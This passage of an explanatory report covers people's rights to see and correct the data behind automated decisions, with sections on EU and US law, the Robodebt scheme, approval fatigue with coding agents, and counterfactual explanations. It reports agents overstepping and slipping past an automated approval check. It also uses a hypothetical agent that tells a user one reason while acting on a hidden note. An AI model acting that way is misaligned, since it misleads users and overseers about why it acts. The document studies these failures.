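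Reed could also ask the landlord for a copy of his data at any time, even if he had not been refused. The landlord would have one month to respond, or up to three if the request was complex. Reed would have a right to have errors corrected without undue delay. While the landlord checked whether the judgment was his, he could demand that it stop using the record except for limited purposes. The US procedure has no general equivalent of that pause. If the landlord turned down his request, Reed could complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

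The person asking for a correction may have to supply evidence, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has limited what organisations can demand. In *Deldits*, decided in March 2025, a refugee in Hungary asked the authorities to correct the gender recorded in the asylum register. The Court held that the authorities could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but not for proof of surgery.

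People have further rights over decisions that software makes alone. An organisation may make a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. These rights would probably cover a tenancy refusal that an agent writes and sends by itself. They would not apply if a clerk read the application and made up her own mind, even if an agent had supplied the false record.

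The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person can ask an organisation that used a listed high-risk system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems for recruitment, credit assessment, some insurance and public benefits. It doesn't include ordinary tenant screening, so Reed would get this explanation only if the landlord's agent fell into a listed category, for example because it assessed his creditworthiness.

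The right itself had a starting date of 2 August 2026. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for the high-risk systems on this list to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Anyone asked for an explanation before then may argue that no system yet legally counts as high-risk.

The GDPR may change too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Reed wants his data to challenge a refusal, so a landlord might use this new rule to question his motives. The Commission also proposed making automated decisions easier to justify as necessary for a contract. Both proposals are separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties.

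### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria rulings

Organisations often split a decision between a company that calculates a score and another that acts on it. In 2023, the Court of Justice considered such a case, involving SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete entries they considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied information.

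The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding on the contract. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it since the bank made the decision.

The same reasoning could apply to tenant screening. If a company produces a suitability score and landlords nearly always follow it, the company may owe applicants the rights that apply to automated decisions. A landlord couldn't remove those rights by having a clerk approve every score. But the ruling doesn't settle how heavily the recipient must rely on a score for these rights to apply, and an applicant would find it hard to prove what the landlord usually does.

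In its February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court explained what such a company has to disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check by the credit company had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, nor would a detailed description of every computing step, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

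The Court suggested that one suitable method would be to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the test for whether a false premise caused an action. Reed could act immediately on "Without the eviction judgment, the system would have accepted you", whereas a list of forty variables and their weights might never lead him to the error.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company can't refuse to answer on that ground alone. It must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would expose a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law didn't allow that blanket rule.

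This is a sensible compromise because an independent body can check whether the secret is real without publishing it. But the process is slow. The customer won her argument about a €10 phone contract only after her case reached the EU's highest court.

### Colorado and California

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, regulates automated decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader AI law that the state passed in 2024 and never put into effect. The new law covers software used in decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services, if the software's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in the decision. Unlike the Fair Credit Reporting Act, it applies no matter who gathered the data, so it would cover a Colorado landlord whose screening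 agent searched the court website itself.

The landlord would have to give notice that it uses such a system, though a prominent public notice would be enough. Within 30 days of refusing Reed, it would have to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, explain his rights, and tell him how to ask for more information, including the kinds of personal data used and their sources. If he asked, it would also have to tell him how to obtain and correct his data, although the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores from correction.

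He can also ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law requires the reviewer to have the authority to overturn the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply defer to the system. A reviewer who opened the court file and compared birth dates would probably find the error in Reed's case. But a landlord with one flat might argue that a review isn't commercially reasonable.

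Reed would learn much more at the start under the state's proposed rules. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the notice to give the principal reasons for the refusal, and a vague reference to internal standards would not be enough. If an inference contributed, the notice would have to identify it and the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant has to pay a double deposit because of a risk score for property damage. The notice would state that she scored 82 out of 100 and that the score came from her rental history and credit score.

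Seyfarth explains that people could also request the scores and inferences used about them, in a form that helps them decide whether to seek a correction. According to Ogletree Deakins, the organisation would have 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete it, and would have to suspend the adverse outcome where possible while it considered a correction. The suspension would partly solve the problem of timing for people who could lose something they already have, such as a benefit or a scholarship. It would help Reed less if the flat had gone by the time he asked.

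The state revised the draft in October, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January. Businesses object that this leaves them no time to prepare. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months between the publication of the final rules and the start of the duties, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. He also complains that the state hasn't published figures on the cost of compliance. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

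Enforcement is likely to be the law's weak point, because an organisation that ignores one applicant's request runs little risk of state action. Reed can't sue under the law; only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually first give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible. The legislature provided $46,190 for the extra work in the first budget year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

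Colorado is also more lenient than the EU about letting companies withhold trade secrets. The landlord must tell Reed if it withholds any, but the law doesn't provide for anyone independent to check that the information really is a trade secret. The law also may not cover general-purpose assistants. It excludes software that answers questions or generates content if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. A landlord who breaks those terms by asking an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants might therefore argue that the law doesn't apply, although configuring the chatbot for that purpose would weaken the argument.

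Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but have a narrower scope. They apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, hold personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The system must also make the decision without meaningful human involvement. The rules don't apply if a person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision. A landlord with a few flats would almost certainly fall outside the rules too.

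Where the rules apply, they give people more before the decision than Colorado's law does. Before a business uses the system, it must explain how the system works and which categories of information affect its output. It must generally also let people either opt out in favour of another process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Some hiring and admissions systems are exempt from this requirement if they only assess ability and don't discriminate unlawfully. People can also ask what output the system produced about them and how the business used it. The rules don't mention correction, so a person who finds a mistake has to rely on the separate right to correct personal information in California's privacy law.

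### Kistler v. Eightfold

A lawsuit in California is testing whether the 1970 Act already covers AI systems that assess people. On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which helps large employers rank job applicants. They accuse it of creating "hidden credit reports" on job seekers, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. Both women had applied for jobs with employers that used Eightfold's platform, and both were rejected.

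According to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's "Match Score", which ranks candidates, is a consumer report. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency. The complaint alleges that the company scraped data on more than a billion workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*. The complaint also alleges that the platform labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human read their applications, as Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports.

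If the lawsuit's theory is right, employers should have shown applicants the report before rejecting them, and applicants should have been able to dispute it. *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants' Data* quotes the complaint's demand for "sufficient and timely notification" of an intended rejection and a copy of the report. An applicant whose profile had the wrong job history could then have corrected it before the employer decided.

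The law firm Fox Rothschild, in *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), considers the argument stronger the further a tool goes beyond organising facts such as job titles and dates. It says Eightfold's scoring includes "hireability" and similarity to high-performing employees, which are clearly assessments. The CFPB took a similar position in October 2024, telling employers that the Act often governs background reports and scores from third parties, according to Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024). The CFPB withdrew that guidance in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents, so the plaintiffs have to rely on the Act itself.

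Eightfold denies the allegations. It has said publicly that its platform uses data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media. This factual dispute matters legally because a company that only sorts the CVs an employer sends it looks much less like a credit bureau than one that compiles its own profiles. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* points to two defences the court may have to consider. The Act exempts reports that contain only a company's own dealings with the consumer, and a software supplier might not be assembling information for the purpose of supplying consumer reports.

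A precedent favours Eightfold on the second point. In 2019, the federal appeals court that covers California held that Fannie Mae, the US mortgage finance company, wasn't a consumer reporting agency when it supplied software that lenders themselves used to evaluate borrowers. Kistler and Bhaumik therefore have to show that Eightfold does more than supply a tool, and the obvious way is to prove their claim that it gathers outside data.

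Eightfold moved the case to federal court on 2 March. It had until 20 April to ask the judge to dismiss the claims, and the court scheduled a first case conference for 4 June, according to the training company AI CERTs. At the end of April, the allegations had not been proven, and the court had not decided whether an AI hiring score is a consumer report.

The answer will matter beyond hiring. A company that sells landlords an agent that looks up applicants, combines the results and recommends a refusal could also say that it only supplies software. If courts accept that argument, a landlord could replace a regulated screening company with an agent that does the same work, and applicants would lose the rights they have had since 1970. If courts reject it, the company would have to show applicants their files, investigate disputes and delete what it can't verify.

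### How the rules compare

| Law | What people see | When | Who gets it | Who judges a dispute | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, general rule | A notice naming the agency; the file on request | After the decision | People refused because of a consumer report | The agency, then a court | 30 days, or up to 45 |
| The same Act, employment rule | The report itself | Before the decision | Job applicants and employees | The agency, then a court | The same; no fixed wait before the decision |
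| GDPR, access and rectification | The data and their source | On request, at any time | Anyone whose data an organisation handles | The organisation, then an authority or court | One month, or up to three |
| GDPR, automated decisions | How the system used the data to reach the result | On request | People subject to significant decisions by software alone | A person at the organisation, then an authority or court | One month, or up to three |
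| EU AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision, on request | People harmed by decisions using listed high-risk systems | No correction procedure of its own | None stated |
| Colorado | The decision, the system's role and how to get more information | Within 30 days after the decision | People with an adverse outcome in a covered field | A human reviewer at the organisation; only the attorney general can enforce | None in the statute; 45 days for review in the August draft |
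| California | How the system works; its output on request | Before use, and afterwards on request | People subject to fully automated decisions by larger businesses | The business, with a human appeal in some cases; state regulators enforce | Usually 45 days, or up to 90 |

Few of these duties apply to a private person who uses a personal agent. Suppose Ruth Keller asks her agent to shortlist babysitters, and it leaves out a woman because it found a news story about a criminal with the same name. Colorado's law applies only to people doing business in the state, and California's rules apply only to larger businesses. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which would probably include this search.

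The Fair Credit Reporting Act has no such exemption for private individuals. Keller would have to show the babysitter a background-check company's report before rejecting her because of it. But a web search by Keller's own agent is a consumer report only if the agent's provider counts as a consumer reporting agency, which again depends on the question in the Eightfold case.

The GDPR's household exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the agent, so the babysitter could ask that company what it holds about her, but she would first have to learn that Keller had used its product. Keller can ask about her own data much more easily, because she knows which company to ask. She could use the GDPR to have the note about going home midweek corrected. The company would normally have a month to reply, and Keller might make her next trip before then.

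## The view that errors should be caught without relying on the people affected

To clear his name under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Thomas Reed has to request his file, dispute the eviction judgment and wait about a month. The screening company could have spared him this by comparing two birth dates before it sold the report. People who hold the fifth view think the company should have to make that comparison, whether or not Reed ever complains.

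They argue that showing people premises moves the work of catching errors onto those least able to do it. A screening company produces thousands of reports and knows how its matching works, while Reed sees one refusal, at a time when he needs somewhere to live. Showing him the judgment can also shift the blame for the company's mistake onto him, because if he doesn't answer in time, the company can say that he had his chance.

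On this view, the organisation that runs an agent should verify facts at their source before the agent acts on them. It should also investigate a random sample of the agent's decisions to learn how many were wrong, and let outsiders audit the results. In Ruth Keller's case, the agent would look up her booking in the airline's system instead of trusting an old email, and would find the Friday flight without asking her.

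### The Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme that showed people a premise and invited them to correct it. Robodebt, as it became known, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used ordinary data-matching software, not AI agents. *Operation Myrtleford*, a report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), and the Royal Commission's own overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describe how it worked:

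1. The Department of Human Services obtained each person's yearly income, as reported by employers, from the tax office.
2. Software compared this with the income the person had declared while on benefit.
3. If the two differed, a letter told the person to go online and confirm or explain the employer's figure.
4. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
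5. Where the average for a fortnight was too high for the benefit paid, the department demanded money back, and it could add a 10 per cent penalty.

The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so step 4 could create a debt out of nothing. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and lives on benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, in which she truthfully reports no income. The software averages her pay over the year:

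A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

It now looks as though she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit and hid it. To see what this could cost her, take some simplified, made-up rules. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, she may earn A$150 without losing any of it, and she loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. The false debt is then:

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$5,525

With the penalty, the department demands A$6,077.50 from someone who owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady pay. An article on Austaxpolicy points out that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

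If this woman went online, she would see the figure of A$26,000. It was correct, so she might well confirm it. Many people did, and the department hadn't warned them that it would use their answer to calculate a debt by averaging. The department wrongly assumed that she had earned the money evenly, and it didn't ask her about that in the letter.

People who wanted to dispute a figure often lacked the evidence. The department asked about income from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people didn't want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

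Officials could have predicted the low response. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* reports that in a pilot of 1,000 people, 58 per cent of those who received a letter didn't respond, and that a departmental brief described them as choosing not to make contact. But some had moved house, some hadn't understood the letter, and others thought their dealings with the department were long over. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online system.

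Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, used their legal powers to get detailed pay records from the employer. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 letters a week and left the recipients to find those records.

Officials then used the invitation to correct the data as a defence. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about this in 2017, senior officials replied that the department had since changed the process to let people correct the figures. This was untrue, because the plan had always included that step. The Ombudsman reported that the system produced accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited his report against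 their critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

When some people appealed to a tribunal and won, the department recalculated their debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It didn't stop relying solely on averages until November 2019, after two people had taken it to the Federal Court and the government's chief legal adviser had concluded that averages couldn't prove a debt.

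A Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and cancelled the unpaid debts. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide as a result of the scheme, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In June 2026, a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, and the total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

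A small audit would have exposed the problem before the national launch, without anyone having to complain. Suppose one averaged debt in five was wrong. If officials had checked 50 random debts against employers' pay records, the chance of finding no wrong debts would have been 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. But the department launched the online system without properly evaluating its pilot.

### How often people find errors in their credit files

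Robodebt asked people about old income but hid the assumption that mattered. Credit reports are a fairer test of whether people can find errors, because they contain specific claims about accounts and payments that people can check against what they know.

For a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission recruited 1,001 people whose ages, backgrounds and credit scores resembled those of the general public. They reviewed their reports from the three main credit bureaus, 2,968 in all, with a study associate who helped them identify possible errors and encouraged them to dispute any that mattered. One in four people found a possible error that might affect their credit score, and one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. For 5 per cent, the errors could have meant paying more for products such as car loans.

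Many people can find errors with help, then, but few seem to try without it. *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, from the credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, cites a regulator's finding that between 1.3 and 3.9 per cent of consumers file a dispute. Even if all those disputes were justified, most people with a correctable error would not have filed one. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups. According to PERC (2017), a research group that ran a similar study, only 3.9 per cent of the people invited to join the commission's study took part, and they may have differed from those who declined.

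A newer survey found more errors. In Consumer Reports' *Almost half of participants in Credit Checkup study find errors* (2024), 44 per cent of volunteers who managed to check their report found at least one error, and more than a quarter found a serious one. In an earlier round with nearly 6,000 volunteers, 34 per cent had found an error, though only 11 per cent found one in their account information, according to Consumer Reports (2021). People who already suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer, so neither survey shows how common errors are. The 2024 survey is better evidence of how hard it is to check a report. Money Talks News' *Credit report errors are more common than you might think* explains that only about 3,200 of the 4,300 people asked could get their report, and that some couldn't get past the security questions.

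Some people also give up on correcting errors. The Federal Trade Commission later surveyed 121 participants whose disputes hadn't been fully resolved. Of these, 84 still believed their report was wrong, and half of the 84 planned to drop the matter.

Much less is known about how many people check an assistant's memory, and nobody appears to have published figures. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 users in China. Several thought that an assistant remembers things only within one conversation, which would give them no reason to open the memory page. One was unsure whether a memory feature existed, and an AI researcher had never used it. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common these beliefs are.

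### Approving an agent's actions without reading

Coding agents provide the best data on how people respond when an agent asks before acting. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user to approve commands before it runs them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests, up from 93 per cent in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in a test environment and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

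Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own files, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also promoting the alternative, an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Even so, the result casts serious doubt on approval as a safeguard. If a user has a 5 per cent chance of spotting an error that would cost her $400, the asking rule justifies a $2 interruption only when the agent's premise has at least a 10 per cent chance of being false.

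People check some requests more carefully than others. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work. Some of these rejections are surely about taste, not mistakes. But the rate suggests that an agent should put its premises in one plan at the start instead of spreading them over many small requests.

An automated check avoids lapses in human attention, but it can miss dangerous actions. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it still lets through 11 per cent of dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

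More importantly, this check isn't designed to find false premises. In one incident, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The check would block this because the user hadn't named that job. But it reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the output of the agent's tools, so it can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up. If Keller had told her agent to cancel any hotel nights she didn't need, the check would probably have allowed the cancellation.

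### Designs that make people check

Experiments suggest that the form of a request affects overreliance, the tendency to accept a system's advice when it is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the advice with an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These obstacles reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

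An agent could use the same idea by asking Keller "When do you fly home?" instead of "You fly home on Wednesday, OK?" She could say yes to the Wednesday question without thinking, but she has to recall the date to answer the open one. Open questions take more effort to answer, so an agent should save them for high-stakes actions.

Making a claim easier to check also helps. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. Overreliance also fell when more money was at stake. The Robodebt letters made debts hard to check, because people had to reconstruct years of fortnightly pay.

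Better questions still depend on people answering them helpfully. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated user behaviors that made agents fail, while keeping the tasks solvable. Success rates fell in all 28 combinations of agent and task area, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. The drop would be smaller with ordinary users, because the search looked for difficult ones. But tests that use only cooperative users probably overstate how well asking works.

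### Counterfactual explanations

If people can't check everything, an organisation might tell them only what made the difference to the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to a person's data that would have led to a different result, such as "You would have got the loan if your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000." The explanation is meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and the organisation can give it without revealing how its model works.

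To find one, software looks for altered data *x*′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the person's real data, *f* is the model that calculates the score, and *y* is the score the person needs. The first term penalises changes that don't produce that score, and the weight λ sets how strictly. The second term, *d*, measures how far the altered data are from the real data, which favours small changes.

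Take an invented scoring rule for Reed's flat. An applicant starts with 30 points, gets one point for each $100 of monthly income, and loses 15 for an eviction judgment. The landlord accepts anyone with at least 70. Reed earns $4,000 a month, so his score is 30 + 40 − 15 = 55. Two changes would each bring it to exactly 70:

| Explanation | Change in the data | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
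| "You would have been accepted without the eviction judgment" | Remove the judgment | Yes, because Reed knows he was never evicted |
| "You would have been accepted with an income of $5,500 a month" | Add $1,500 to his income | No, although it is true |

The explanation Reed gets depends on how the software measures distance. Suppose removing a judgment counts as a distance of 1. If every $1,000 of income also counts as 1, the extra income is a distance of 1.5, so the explanation Reed gets is about the judgment. If every $2,000 counts as 1, the extra income is a distance of only 0.75, so the explanation is that he needs to earn more. He might then look for a cheaper flat and never learn about the judgment. Wachter and her co-authors suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help here.

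Giving the woman in the Robodebt example several counterfactuals would not have helped her. Under the made-up benefit rules, the software could truthfully have told her that she would owe nothing if she had earned A$3,900 or less that year, because that averages A$150 a fortnight. But her yearly income was correct, and the error was in the averaging. A counterfactual explanation changes the data but not the rule, so to reveal this kind of error, an organisation has to state its assumption: "We assumed that you earned the same amount in every fortnight."

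### What only the person knows

The main objection to leaving people out is that some facts aren't recorded anywhere. If Keller decides to stay in Lisbon for the weekend but hasn't yet changed her flight, the airline's system will still show her leaving on Friday. The agent can't find this error by checking the airline's system, but Keller could correct it in a few words.

Checking a fact against its source also repeats any errors in the source. Reed's case is what Consumer Reports (2021) calls a "mixed file", in which information about someone with a similar name ends up in the wrong report. If the landlord's agent goes back to the court's website, it will find the same judgment against the same name and may become more confident that the judgment is Reed's. The check helps only if it adds new information, such as a birth date. If the court doesn't publish birth dates, Reed may be the only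 person who can settle the matter quickly.

Audits have a similar gap, because they find common errors more easily than rare ones. If a mix-up like Reed's affects one applicant in 1,000, a random sample of 50 decisions has about a 95 per cent chance of containing none. The auditor would then report no errors, and the mix-up that kept Reed from getting a flat would go uncorrected.

An organisation may also not want to find its own errors. Australian officials had legal advice, a pilot and an investigation by the Ombudsman, yet the Robodebt scheme continued for years. Much of the pressure that ended it came from people who knew that their debts were wrong and told journalists, tribunals and courts. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence against making the people affected responsible for correcting errors, but it does not justify excluding them.

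### Dividing the work

A sensible scheme would give each check to whoever can do it most easily and reliably. The Fair Credit Reporting Act goes some way towards this by requiring "maximum possible accuracy" in credit reports (Consumer Reports, 2024). Consumer Reports also wants credit bureaus to analyse disputes independently of the company that supplied the data. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review for people affected by automated decisions, plain-language explanations, access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts, and consideration of a public body to audit such systems.

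Applied to agents, the division might look like this:

| Who | Before the agent acts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation that runs the agent | Checks facts at the source; states the remaining premises, including assumptions, while there is time to object | Investigates a random sample of decisions; fixes the rule as well as the individual case |
| The supplier of records | Never reports a match on name and place alone | Investigates disputes itself instead of asking whoever sent the data to confirm them |
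| The person concerned | Answers questions about matters that no record settles | Reports errors, without having to prove what the organisation could look up |
| An independent auditor | Reviews the rules and the results of any pilot | Draws its own samples and obtains documents directly |

The supplier's duty can be built into the tool, as in the street check that Zhao and colleagues tested, so nobody has to remember it. A private user such as Keller can't run audits, so the company that provides her agent would have to run them.

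The scheme also needs a rule for when the person doesn't reply. The organisation shouldn't treat silence as confirmation of the claim. It should find another source or drop the action, unless it can easily undo the action later. Under this rule, the Australian department would have written, "We are assuming that you earned A$1,000 in each of these fortnights. Is that right?" If it got no answer, an official would have asked the employer for the pay records before demanding any money.

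That would have made each case more expensive, and the department could have pursued far fewer of them. The loss might have been small. The Royal Commission thought the 20,000 reviews officials had already done for each year had probably recovered most of the money people really owed.

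## Whether the premise shown is the one that drives the action

Suppose Ruth Keller's agent writes to her, "You fly home on Wednesday, so I'm about to cancel your last two nights." She replies that she flies on Friday. The agent thanks her and corrects her calendar, but it cancels the nights anyway because its decision depended on a stored note that she usually goes home midweek, not on the date it showed her.

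Correcting a displayed premise helps only if the action depended on it. This limitation applies to displays of a model's beliefs, memories that users can inspect, and agents that state their premises. Showing an irrelevant premise can even do harm, because a user who checks it and finds it true may approve the action with more confidence than before.

### Changing the premise and running the agent again

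*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the premise shown influenced the action. The basic test, which also distinguishes a false premise from a bad goal, is to change only that premise and see whether the action changes. Agents don't behave identically every time, so a tester has to run each version repeatedly and compare how often the action occurs.

The table gives invented results for three agents that all tell Keller they are cancelling because of her Wednesday flight. Each number is how often the agent cancels in 30 runs.

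| Flight confirmation | "Goes home midweek" note | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Present | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Friday | Present | 2 | 27 | 27 |
| Wednesday | Deleted | 27 | 3 | 27 |
| Friday | Deleted | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Agent A's message is faithful, and correcting the date lets Keller keep her room. Agent B acts on the note, so its message is misleading. For Agent C, either premise alone is enough to make it act. A tester who changed only one premise at a time would conclude that neither mattered, and Keller would have to correct both to keep her room.

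The tester has to change the date everywhere it appears and keep everything else fixed. If the tester changes the date in the email but leaves Wednesday in the calendar, the agent may stop because the two conflict, and the tester learns little about which one it relied on.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test for ordinary chatbot conversations. Their system collects 30 responses to a prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the model had relied on the names.

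Reading the model's activations could not replace running it again to test an edit. The researchers gave a predictor model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions didn't improve when it could also use any of three tools for reading activations, which included activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link between them for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

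Models also showed no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Training on these experiments made them better at predicting how an edit would change their answers, but a different model that Karvonen and colleagues trained on the same data predicted the changes equally well. They made this comparison with only two small models, but it gives no reason to trust an agent's explanation of its actions more than a well-informed outsider's.

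### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

An agent might also hold the right belief but fail to act on it. Okcu and colleagues studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. The agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move it saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

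They estimated the agent's beliefs in two ways. They used probes on activations from just before and just after the reasoning to estimate its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also asked the model questions, such as whether the square to its left was a wall. In three cases the model correctly answered that a square was blocked, although it had chosen to move there. It may have worked this out only when asked, so the researchers excluded these answers from their main calculation.

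That calculation also needs to know what the agent prefers. The researchers assigned a value to each possible state of the game, choosing the values that best explained the agent's moves. They could then calculate its *regret*, the value it lost compared with always knowing the true state and choosing the best move. Regret has two parts:

- The *belief-action gap*, R, is the value of the best action given the agent's beliefs, minus the value of the action it chose.
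- The *value of perfect information*, I, is the extra value it could expect if it learned the true state before choosing.

Keller's hotel booking is a small example, with made-up numbers. The agent assigns a 0.7 chance to her leaving on Wednesday and a 0.3 chance to her staying. Cancelling the room (action A) is worth 1 if she leaves and 0 if she stays. Keeping it (action B) is worth 0.4 if she leaves and 0.9 if she stays.

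| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 | 0.70 |
| Keep the room | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.55 |
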